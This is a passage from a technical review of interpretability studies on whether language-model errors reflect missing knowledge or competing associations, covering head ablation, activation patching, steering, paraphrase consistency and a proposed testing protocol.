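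The opposing 6 points could come from one bad head or from 600 neurons that contribute 0.01 points each. Strengthening the good heads works in both cases, but removing the ten worst components works only in the first. Researchers can therefore use strengthening to test whether the network contains the right answer, and removal to test whether the competitor depends on a few components that the target doesn't need. Rai and colleagues ran only the strengthening test.

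They also found that several parts of a network can support the right answer. In Pythia-6.9b, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100%. But strengthening a head that a task needs can also lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy was about 100% when the researchers strengthened ten good heads. It fell to 4% when they also strengthened five heads that contribute to the task at earlier positions in the text, perhaps because later components depend on those heads' outputs staying at their usual strength.

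The same method helped much less with arithmetic. The researchers gave three models problems with whole numbers up to 500 and strengthened the 30 heads that most often promoted the right answer.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
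| Llama3-8b | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

GPT-2 XL failed every addition problem both before and after the change, as one would expect if it had never learned to add such numbers and had no right answer to strengthen. Pythia gained 20 points in multiplication, which suggests that it could already work out some of the products it had been getting wrong.

However, the contrast between parentheses and addition isn't a clean comparison of interference with ignorance, because addition has hundreds of possible answers instead of four and the researchers ranked the heads differently. A failed repair can also mislead. GPT-2 Small had as many heads that were accurate with four parentheses as GPT-2 Medium (one each), and its top heads scored about as well for reliability. Yet the repair worked in GPT-2 Medium and failed in GPT-2 Small, and Rai and colleagues couldn't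 explain why. A more direct test for GPT-2 XL would check whether any component ranks the right sum above the other possible answers.

### Removing heads to improve a task

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) ran the removal test in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looking for small groups of heads whose removal improves a model on a given task without further training. Other researchers had found such heads in narrower settings. According to the paper, Held and Yang removed heads that made languages interfere with one another, and Jin and colleagues removed heads involved in conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and its input text.

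The researchers first set the output of each head to zero, one head at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on a set of practice questions. They kept the ten heads whose removal raised accuracy most and then tried every group of one, two or three of them (10 + 45 + 120 = 175 groups). They chose the best group before testing it on questions that were not used in the search.

They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters each on arithmetic, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), choosing the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and writing short programs (MBPP). The table gives the gains on the new questions in percentage points.

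| Model | Arithmetic | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy improved from 70.4% to 83.5%, or 131 more right answers out of 1,000, which is far too many to be luck. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, such as Qwen's gain of 14 questions out of 1,000 in arithmetic and SmolLM3's gain of eight problems out of 500 in programming.

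Removing heads can't teach a model to add, and a general preference for some answers would rarely produce the right sum, so SmolLM3 could probably already do much of the arithmetic that it got wrong. The removed heads might also have led it to write some correct answers in a form that the scoring program rejected, which would explain part of the gain.

The yes-or-no questions are weaker evidence. If a model answers "no" too often, removing any head that favours "no" will raise its accuracy, even if the model's comprehension of the passages doesn't improve.

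The results don't identify any competing associations either. Nguyen and colleagues point out that removing a head doesn't reveal what it was computing. To connect the arithmetic gain to interference, one would have to show that the removed heads had been raising the scores of the wrong sums that SmolLM3 gave.

#### How training could create such a head

It may seem odd that training would leave a model with heads that make it worse. Nguyen and colleagues show with a small mathematical model how this can happen even when training succeeds completely. The model has three heads and learns two tasks. In each task, the inputs are random variables that equal +1 or −1, and a, b and c are fixed positive numbers:

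- Task A has inputs U and V, and the right answer is bV.
- Task B has inputs U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW.

The correct weight on U is 0 in Task A and a in Task B. The model can learn only one weight for both tasks, and the one that minimises the average squared error is a/2.

If a = 2, the model gives U a weight of 1. On Task A, it adds a 1 or −1 that doesn't belong in the answer, so its squared error is 1. On Task B, it counts only half of U's contribution, so its squared error is also 1. Removing the head that carries U reduces the error on Task A to 0 but raises it on Task B to 4, so the average error rises from 1 to 2. The original model was already the best available for the two tasks together.

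Removal works this well only if one head carries U and nothing else that matters. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from very small random weights concentrates each input in a single head, and that each of the three heads is equally likely to be the one. V ends up in a different head from U with probability 2/3, and so does W, so the probability that neither shares a head with U is 4/9.

In this theory, the model learned U because it is useful on Task B, but U acts as a competitor on Task A. If the same thing happens in real models, removing the heads that hurt SmolLM3's arithmetic should make it worse at something else. The reported gains are on the same tasks the researchers used to choose the heads, so they can't show whether the model got worse at other tasks.

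The theory assumes that the model can't change U's weight to suit the task. Real models can usually identify the kind of problem from the prompt, which should reduce such conflicts, though the car-wash errors suggest that some remain. Nguyen and colleagues say they haven't shown that this mechanism produced the gains in their language models.

### When larger removals destroy the skill

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, removed far more heads. They had StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, fill short gaps in Java programs. They trained a classifier to predict from the model's attention patterns whether the model would fill a gap correctly. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the kind of gap. They then zeroed the heads that most influenced its predictions, starting with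 one and going up to 800.

Each test used 1,000 gaps that the model had filled correctly and 1,000 that it had filled wrongly. Removing a few heads helped. The best result was a net gain of 271 right answers, when a 15-billion-parameter model had to predict the end of a line. Removing many more heads made performance collapse, and the model then filled all 2,000 gaps wrongly. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, the collapse occurred after the removal of between 100 and 400 heads, depending on the task and on which heads the researchers removed. Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline.

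Katzy and colleagues suggest that several groups of components compete to produce the answer. Removing a few heads might resolve the competition, while removing many would destroy the last working group. They say this explanation needs more research, and one of their own results makes it harder to accept. Accuracy rose when they removed heads that the classifier associated with wrong answers, but also when they removed heads it associated with right ones. If the first kind carried competing associations and the second kind carried the correct ones, removing the second kind should have lowered accuracy.

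The gain may also be much smaller in normal use, because half of the test questions were ones the model had got wrong. Suppose a removal corrects 300 of 1,000 wrong answers and breaks 30 of 1,000 right ones, for a net gain of 270. At the same rates, a model that is normally right 90% of the time would gain 3 correct answers per 100 questions (30% of 10) and lose 2.7 (3% of 90), which is almost no improvement.

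### When the target needs the same heads

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested heads that respond to details that shouldn't affect the answer. One of their questions asks whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove. The right answer is "colder", but "soup" and "stove" both suggest "warmer".

The researchers used activation patching to find the heads involved. For each question, they made versions that changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing a painting with a mountain, and others that changed a relation the answer depends on, such as replacing north with south. They patched in each head's values from these versions and measured how much the margin changed. They called a head *content-sensitive* if changing the irrelevant details had the larger effect.

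Across 15 models, removing these heads lowered the average margin by about 0.26 points more than removing the same number of random heads did. Removing them should have improved the answers if they mainly supported competitors. It also made the models' answers less like those of people, who often make the same mistakes.

The exception was gemma-4-12b, whose margin was about 0.65 points higher after removing the content-sensitive heads than after removing random heads, and about 3.4 points higher on a second set of questions. But the margin was higher still after removing the heads that respond to the relevant relation, so the result doesn't single out the content-sensitive heads as the source of error. It also doesn't show that the model did better than it had with all its heads, because the comparison is with random removal.

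The overall result probably arises because the same associations often support the right answer. When the soup is on the stove, the association between "stove" and "warmer" is correct. Removing it would fix some answers and spoil others, as in the second row of the table at the start of this section.

### Copying values instead of removing them

Activation patching can change what a component contributes without switching it off. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered wrongly in one format and correctly in another when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful run into the failing one corrected the answer. Copying in the other direction made a correct answer wrong. When Sandoval copied whole layers, the model produced gibberish.

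The model evidently had the right answer, since it answered correctly in the simpler format. But the repair is less general than the reported success in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials suggests. Sandoval ran the model with random sampling turned off, so repeating the same question adds little evidence. Only two of the five number pairs tested produced the error, and the repair worked for one of them.

Sandoval also reports that any eight even-numbered heads in the layer were enough to repair the error, while no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. This is surprising because the numbering of heads is largely arbitrary. The result would need testing on more questions before anyone builds on it.

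The repair also doesn't identify a competitor, since the copied values may simply have carried the right answer across.

### Components that suppress answers

Some components inhibit an answer in the strict sense, lowering its score instead of raising a rival's. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that acts when earlier layers predict a word already in the prompt. If the text has mentioned Paris and the model is about to write "Paris" again, the head attends to the earlier mention and lowers the score of "Paris".

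Removing the head should therefore cause more unwanted repetitions, as removing a suppressor would in the earlier comparison, but it should help when the repeated word is the right answer. An improvement after removal could mean that a head had been suppressing the target rather than supporting a competitor.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a group of internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, by default, lead the model to say it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question mentions something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entities" feature inhibits this default and the model answers. The model declines when asked about a made-up person called Michael Batkin.

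When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model quite consistently produced the answer that Batkin plays chess. They also found that the known-entity feature sometimes activates without this intervention when the model can identify a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then produces an invented answer.

Such an invented answer is still an ignorance error. Turning the feature off would restore the model's default refusal to answer, but it wouldn't supply the missing fact. Interference could occur in the opposite case, where the default refusal outweighs an answer that the model has stored. Switching off the refusal would then recover the answer. But the Batkin experiment shows that switching it off can also produce an invented answer, so getting an answer doesn't prove that the model had stored it.

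### What removal can and can't show

The effect of removing a component is harder to interpret because the rest of the network can change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, another increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation. If a head adds 0.5 points to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The score may also fall by more than 0.5, because later components work worse without the head. These effects could hide or exaggerate the benefit of removing a component that supports a competing answer.

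In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most of this compensation is not a reaction to damage. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the information behind the verdict. They then gradually varied these *core* neurons and measured how much other components contributed to the right verdict.

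They express each setting as a *dose*, λ. If a core neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and m is halfway between them, then setting the neuron to v gives

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value it would have for the opposite verdict. For doses between −1 and 1, another component's contribution to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

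contribution = own effect + γλ

For example, take a component with an own effect of 0.5 and γ = −1. In the normal model, where λ is 1, the component takes 0.5 points away from the right verdict. At λ = 0, it adds 0.5 points. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to start compensating at λ = 0. Ahmad and colleagues call such components *counterweights*. The core neurons could affect 81 of the components they tested. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. These proportions may not hold more widely, because the researchers had selected components connected with words for truth and falsity.

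A counterweight lowers the margin in the normal model by opposing whatever the core neurons support. Removing its influence may therefore improve the answer, so a researcher could easily mistake it for the source of an interference error, even if it contains no association between the question and a particular wrong answer.

The dose formula also shows why switching a component off isn't always neutral. Suppose a neuron has the value 8 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, so that m = 6. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of (0 − 6) / (8 − 6) = −3. This pushes the neuron three times as far towards "false" as a real false statement would, rather than just removing its evidence that the statement is true. The head-removal studies by Nguyen, Katzy, Studdiford and their colleagues all set outputs to zero, so some of their gains and losses may come from pushing components to unusual values.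 Replacing each output with an average from matched prompts would be a useful check, though the resulting dose might not be exactly 0 either.

#### Finding improvements by chance

A search through many removals will find some that seem to help even if none does. Suppose no removal has a real effect and each measured gain has a typical random error of 1 percentage point. The best of 175 independent removals would then appear to help by about 2.7 points. The exaggeration would be smaller in practice because overlapping groups of heads have related results, but it could still account for a modest gain. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their chosen heads on new questions, whereas the pruning experiment on overshadowed facts included no such test.

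Testing a repair on new questions can't rule out a general shift in the model's answers, such as saying "no" less often, because the shift will usually improve accuracy on those questions too. To detect it, the test also needs enough questions on which the newly favoured answer is wrong. The parentheses study includes such cases, because each closing token is right on one task and wrong on the other three.

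#### Competitors with support in many places

A competitor may be supported by so many components that removing a few barely weakens it. In the small Pythia model that gave old values, removing the heads that most promoted those values corrected only 38% of the errors. In the remaining errors, other components may have supported the old values, or something else may have gone wrong. Removing more components doesn't reveal which, because large removals can also destroy the target, as the StarCoder2 results show. Once that happens, an error caused by a widely supported competitor can't be distinguished from one where the target was already missing.

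Damage can also create errors that look like interference. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of a model that names pictures and compared its mistakes with those of 88 people who had language problems after a stroke. The damaged model sometimes gave a related word, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. It made such mistakes on the same pictures as the patients did, to a moderate degree.

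The damage could have caused these errors by weakening the right name without strengthening any competitor. Some patients with frontal-lobe damage solved matchstick problems better than healthy people, but random damage is more likely to remove support for a right answer than the one thing blocking it.

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from open models with at most 15 billion parameters, many of them several years old. Anthropic's study is an exception, but it traced a small number of short prompts and captured only part of the computation. The developers of the strongest current models keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't remove components from those models. In the parentheses study, larger models generally needed fewer strengthened heads than smaller ones, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

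## Which errors change with wording and which do not

Rewording a question to see whether an error goes away requires no access to a model's weights. The margin predicts which errors should. If only the target and one competitor have a realistic chance, softmax reduces to

P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a margin of 0. A small change in either score therefore has the most effect when the two answers are nearly tied.

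| Margin | Target's probability | After a change that adds 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| −2 | 12% | 27% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

With *greedy decoding*, the model always outputs the top-scoring token, so the answer changes only if the margin changes sign. Suppose rewording a question shifts the margin at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the margin starts at −0.5, about 31% of rewordings would produce the target. At −2, about 2% would, and at −5, almost none would.

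Interference should therefore produce some errors that come and go with the wording, because the correct answer and its competitor are nearly tied, and others that are stable and confident, because the competitor is much stronger. The first-token experiments are consistent with this, since the cue worked best on errors where the correct token already ranked near the top.

Rewording can also turn right answers into wrong ones, so a model's average score may barely change even when many of its answers do. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), accuracy stayed stable across paraphrases, but models got many more questions right under at least one paraphrase than under all of them.

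An error that changes with wording may come from interference, but it may also be a guess, since guesses vary too. When two associations are nearly tied, rewording should switch the model between the same two answers, while guesses spread across more answers. This difference is harder to see when a question has few plausible answers, such as which ocean contains a trench. An error that stays the same across wordings is also ambiguous, because a model may keep repeating one popular guess.

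Some answers change between runs even when the wording stays the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed when models were rerun on thousands of paraphrased maths problems with greedy decoding and identical settings. A wording effect no larger than this is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

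In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted factual errors by whether the model had stored the right answer and how certain it was of the wrong one. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

In the test for knowledge, each model saw three example questions and then answered the real one six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. A model counted as knowing the fact if all six answers were right and as not knowing it if none were. The 3% to 5% of questions with mixed results were set aside. The models knew roughly two-thirds of the TriviaQA answers and a third of the Natural Questions answers.

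The researchers then asked the known questions again after different opening text, such as an instruction to be truthful or a story about a weak student taking a hard test. The models now got 4% to 6% of the known questions from TriviaQA wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The new prompts also had one example question instead of three, which may account for some of the changes.

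The model makes these errors even though it knows the answer, since it can produce the answer reliably without being given any part of it. The errors could still come from weak access to that knowledge rather than from interference, because nobody identified a competing association in advance.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The table combines their figures for Mistral-7B into rough shares of all its errors, using first-token probability and assuming that the model also gets the unknown questions wrong after the new opening text.

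| Kind of error | Simhi and colleagues' name | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known, certain | Certainty misalignment | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Known, uncertain | Hesitation | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Not known, certain or uncertain | Uninformed guess or informed hedging | 90.9% | 95.7% |

The test would classify most cases of strong interference as missing knowledge, so the last row can't establish that ignorance causes nearly all errors. The five random samples used a *temperature* of 0.5, which divides every score by 0.5 before softmax and so doubles every margin. A target that trails by 2 points would then have a 1.8% chance per sample, and the model would fail all six attempts about 91% of the time. Gekhman and other colleagues used a similar sampling test in 2024, and their later work on hidden knowledge suggested that such tests can miss answers the model holds.

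To check their sorting, Simhi and colleagues tried *steering*. They took the average difference between a model's internal values on right and wrong answers and added it to 48 attention heads. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. They take the gap as strong validation, because steering adds no facts. The gap fits their account, but the errors on known questions were probably also closer to ties between right and wrong answers, since changing the opening text was enough to cause them. Steering in roughly the right direction should correct more near-ties, whatever their cause.

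#### How stable the certain errors were

If certainty reflects a large margin, errors made with certainty should persist across changes of wording more than uncertain ones. Simhi and colleagues compared errors across pairs of natural-sounding prompts. They measured overlap as the number of errors that both prompts produced divided by the number that at least one produced. When they used first-token probability to measure certainty, the overlap on Natural Questions was 26% to 41% for certain errors, compared with 5% to 14% for random selections of the same number of errors.

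This supports the prediction, but most of the certain errors did not recur. All of them were on questions that the model had answered correctly all six times. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% and only one other answer matters, the margin is −2.2. Six right answers in a row suggest a margin of at least 1 on the original prompt, so the new opening text must have moved it by more than 3 points. Rewording a prompt can evidently shift the margin by much more than the 1 point assumed above, so a confident error on one prompt may not recur when the wording changes.

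The same probability can also mean different things in different models. About 20% of Mistral's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more before instruction tuning (further training on following instructions), and about 20% had a certainty of 0.9 or more after it. A chatbot's greater confidence in a wrong answer may therefore reflect instruction tuning rather than a stronger competing association.

### Errors that survive every rewording

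In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted errors by whether they change. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions, using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. An error is *variable* if the model answers correctly under any of these conditions. It is *consistent* if the model never answers correctly and never expresses doubt. Cases where the model is never right but expresses doubt at least once form a third group.

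Kim and colleagues call variable errors "semantic illusions" and consistent errors "confabulations". The first term comes from a well-known human mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know it was Noah's ark.

| Instructions | Consistent | Variable | Doubt expressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ask for a short answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
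| One also allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

These figures, which use ten paraphrases, probably overstate how often the models held the right answer. A model that guesses with a 2% chance of being right on each paraphrase has an 18% chance of being right at least once in ten paraphrases, and a 45% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable on average, which rules out accidental hints but not lucky guesses.

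Consistent errors may involve facts that the model has stored. A competitor 5 points ahead would win under nearly every wording, so the error would look the same as if the model had never stored the fact. Kim and colleagues allow for this by describing the knowledge as absent or inaccessible. They treat the share of consistent errors as an upper limit because testing more paraphrases can only lower it.

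Allowing "I don't know" as an answer removed about nine-tenths of the consistent errors. If a dominant competing association had caused most of them, they would probably have remained even with that option. This suggests that many consistent errors were weakly held guesses forced by the short-answer format. The evidence is only moderate, however, because a single expression of doubt in any condition reclassifies an error.

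Variable and consistent errors responded very differently to 14 published methods for detecting or correcting them. On average, methods that estimate the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the variable errors they detected but 3.9% of the consistent ones. Only methods that bring in outside information corrected a substantial share of consistent errors, about 20%.

Some of this difference follows from the definitions, because an error that survives every rewording and sampling setting will tend to resist methods that work by sampling again. But Kim and colleagues point out that the difference also appeared for methods that change the model's internal computation. The results still don't show whether the errors come from ignorance or interference, because outside information, such as the scientists' profiles, can correct both kinds.

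### Consistency in current models

The models in these two studies are small. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants. One prompt pairs a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many in front have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

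Random errors alone could produce a drop of this size. If a model is right 96% to 98% of the time and its errors are random, it will be right four times in a row only 85% to 92% of the time. The scores show that strong models occasionally fail at things they can do, which makes complete inability an unlikely explanation, but we can't tell from the scores whether anything competed with the right answer.

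Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so their results also overstate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

The larger limitation for studying interference is that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. If a model misreads a picture, the information it needs may never reach the later layers in usable form, and there is no stored fact for a competing association to outweigh. Expectations could still interfere, for example if a model expects steam because it sees hot coffee, but testing that would require matched pictures. The remaining 27% of errors are more relevant. The exam includes 52 prompts that test whether a model can follow an instruction that goes against its natural output, which resembles the redefined-word task. To show what caused an error, these prompts would need versions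 without the conflict.

Other recent tests suggest that stronger models lose their variable errors first. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models 226 questions about satellite images three times each.

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 190 | 20 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

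Claude Opus 5.5 had 87% fewer questions with mixed results than GPT-6 Luna and 76% fewer that it never got right. The contrast is sharper in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), where models had to diagnose the causes of faults. Replacing Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once in three passes by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved in only some passes fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

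The margin account predicts this. If better training adds 2 points to every margin, an error at −0.5 becomes a fairly secure right answer at 1.5, while an error at −5 rises only to −3 and remains an error. So as models improve, their remaining errors should be more stable. Some may come from interference by a dominant competitor, but errors caused by missing knowledge, misread images or faulty questions would be just as stable.

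### When meaning overrides sentence structure

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) separately varied the strength of the right answer and the familiarity of the wrong one, using nested sentences such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over." To say what bumped the bicycle, a reader has to match each noun with its verb, which gets harder with each added layer.

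Half of the 360 sentences describe plausible events. The others have the same structure but pair nouns with the wrong verbs. For example, a mailman seats a waiter and the waiter delivers mail. In these sentences, the familiar association between "mailman" and "delivered mail" can compete with the answer the grammar requires.

The table shows how accurately Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, answered simple questions about who did what. The *log-odds* of an accuracy p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is the margin that would produce that accuracy.

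| Layers | Plausible | Implausible | Difference in log-odds | Plausible, with thinking | Implausible, with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 1.8 | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 0.5 | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 1.0 | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 1.8 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 1.6 | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 1.7 | 94.6% | 91.9% |

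When models answered without thinking, the gap in accuracy grew from about 4 percentage points with one layer to 38 with six. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models rely more on meaning as sentences become more complex. In log-odds, however, the gap was about as large with one layer as with six, so the evidence for this is less clear. A constant influence from meaning would have little effect on accuracy while the grammar strongly favours the right answer, and a large effect once that support weakens. But the gap in log-odds did grow between two and four layers, so a constant influence doesn't fit all the results.

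The comparison also lacks a neutral condition. A model can guess correctly on plausible sentences from meaning alone, so part of the gap may come from that help rather than from interference in the implausible sentences. A third set of sentences with verbs that suit any of the nouns, such as "saw", would separate the two effects.

Questions about consequences are better evidence of interference because models answered them less accurately when the sentence was plausible. Across the three models without thinking, accuracy was 14.8% on plausible sentences and 20.4% on implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models to wrong answers, but accuracy was so low in both cases that the models may have misunderstood the questions for other reasons. In one written chain of reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "cycled around" as the bicycle's action because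 it made sense, although the grammar required "orbited".

### What sampling, voting and longer reasoning can repair

Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer is a popular way to improve accuracy. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes *self-consistency*, a 2023 version of this method, as effective for structured reasoning but not designed for open-ended problems whose outcomes may include text, code and charts.

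Taking a majority vote over several samples reduces the randomness of sampling but does not change the margin. With two candidates and a margin of 0.5 in favor of the right answer, one sample has a 62% chance of being right, and a majority of 11 has an 80% chance. At a margin of −0.5, a near-tie that favors the wrong answer, voting lowers the chance of being right from 38% to 20%.

Voting across different wordings could do better, because some rewordings may make the target the most likely answer. But on the variable errors that Kim and colleagues found, Gemma answered a median of only 17% of paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. A target with 17% of the votes wins if the other 83% is spread evenly over ten answers, which get about 8% each, but loses if one competitor gets 70%. Voting should therefore help more with weak access, where wrong answers vary, than with interference, where one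 wrong answer recurs.

Repeated sampling is much more useful when a check, such as a test that runs a program, can recognise a right answer. At a margin of −0.5, ten samples include the target 99% of the time. At −5, ten samples include it 6% of the time, and 100 samples about half the time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of the possible gain for engineering software. With one set of tools, Claude Opus 5 solved 96.5% of tasks at least once in three tries, but only 77.1% in all three. If the model never stored a fact, more samples only give it more chances to guess.

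Unlike voting, longer reasoning can correct stable errors as well as near-ties, because the text a model writes becomes part of its prompt and can change the margin. On implausible sentences with six layers of nesting, thinking raised Claude's accuracy from 43.0% to 91.9%. A vote among repeated answers would probably have failed on many of these questions.

Thinking can also reduce accuracy. Claude's fell from 95.0% to 82.5% on medium-difficulty questions about implausible sentences with one layer. These questions included counting the people or things mentioned, and in some written reasoning, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 reached the right count of four and then abandoned it. Kim and colleagues also note that models may elaborate on an early mistake instead of correcting it, in which case the added text supports the competitor.

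How much extra reasoning helps also depends on what the model is missing. In Humanity's First Exam, it helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, presumably because thinking longer about a misread picture doesn't make the picture clearer. Nor does extra reasoning supply a fact the model never stored, unless the model can work it out from other things it knows.

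## How to test whether an error is interference or ignorance

One wrong answer is seldom enough to tell interference from ignorance. It is easier to test wrong answers to many questions of the same kind, where the experimenter can name the likely competing association in advance.

Suppose a small model answers questions about capitals. A user writes that a distributor has its office in Lagos and that the last order came to 40 boxes, then asks for the capital of Nigeria. The target answer is Abuja, and the competitor is Lagos, the country's largest city and former capital. Similar questions are easy to write because many countries, states and provinces have a capital that isn't their largest city.

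| Test | Ignorance predicts | Weak access predicts | Interference predicts | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ask for the fact alone, in several wordings | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | Right in some wordings | Right in most wordings | Answers |
| 2. Count how often wrong answers name the competitor | Scattered answers, or one popular guess | Scattered answers | Mostly the competitor | Answers |
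| 3. Remove the competitor, and separately remove irrelevant text | Wrong either way | Neither removal helps more | Removing the competitor helps more | Answers |
| 4. Vary the competitor's strength | Wrong at every strength | Little change | Right when the competitor is weak, wrong when it is strong | Answers |
| 5. Give a right cue and an equally plausible wrong one | Equal confidence after both | More confidence after the right cue | More confidence after the right cue | Answers and their probabilities |
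| 6. Weaken the competitor's components, and separately weaken random ones | A different wrong answer | No special gain | The right answer returns on new questions | Weights |
| 7. Retrain on the fact and compare with a new fact | No faster than the new fact | Faster | Faster, unless the competitor slows it | Ability to train the model |

No single test distinguishes between ignorance, weak access and interference. Asking for the fact alone, giving a cue or retraining the model can show that it had learned the fact, but weak access and interference give similar results on these tests. Counting wrong answers shows what the model outputs instead, but a competing association can also lead to a wrong answer when the model never learned the right one.

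### Asking for the fact alone

The first test is to ask "What is the capital of Nigeria?" in a new conversation, without the message about the distributor. The experimenter should use several wordings and set the pass mark beforehand, for example four right answers out of five.

A model can pass by luck if its default guess is right, and repeating the question won't expose this because it may make the same guess every time. The capital questions reduce this risk because the obvious guess, the largest city, is always wrong.

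A failure on the isolated question is harder to interpret than a success. The word "Nigeria" may bring up Lagos even when nothing else in the prompt mentions Lagos, so a strong competitor can still cause the error. Weak access to a stored fact can also make the model fail.

It also helps to ask isolated questions about the facts behind the model's right answers. If the isolated questions measure relevant knowledge, a model should make fewer errors on the original questions when it answers the isolated ones correctly. On Hu and colleagues' scientist questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking erred on 19% of the questions for which it got both facts right and on 40% of the rest.

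#### Correcting for guesses

Luck matters more in multiple-choice tests. *Formula Scoring of Multiple choice Tests* (1988), a teaching module, describes the traditional correction, which assumes that a person either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options. If the person knows a share k of the answers and each question has m options, then

share correct = k + (1 − k) / m

and therefore

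k = (share correct − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A model that gets 70% right on questions with four options would know (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%, of the answers and get another 10% right by guessing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of rescaling to compare tests with different numbers of options. Chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1, so a negative score means the model did systematically worse than chance.

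The module calls this view of guessing simplistic, and it fails when a wrong option is attractive. Suppose a model has learned every answer, but a competing association leads it to choose a wrong option on 30% of the questions. It scores 70%, and the formula gives the share it has learned as 60% instead of 100%. Now suppose a model has learned 60% of the answers and picks the competitor so often on the rest that guessing adds only 2 points. It scores 62%, and the formula gives 49% instead of 60%.

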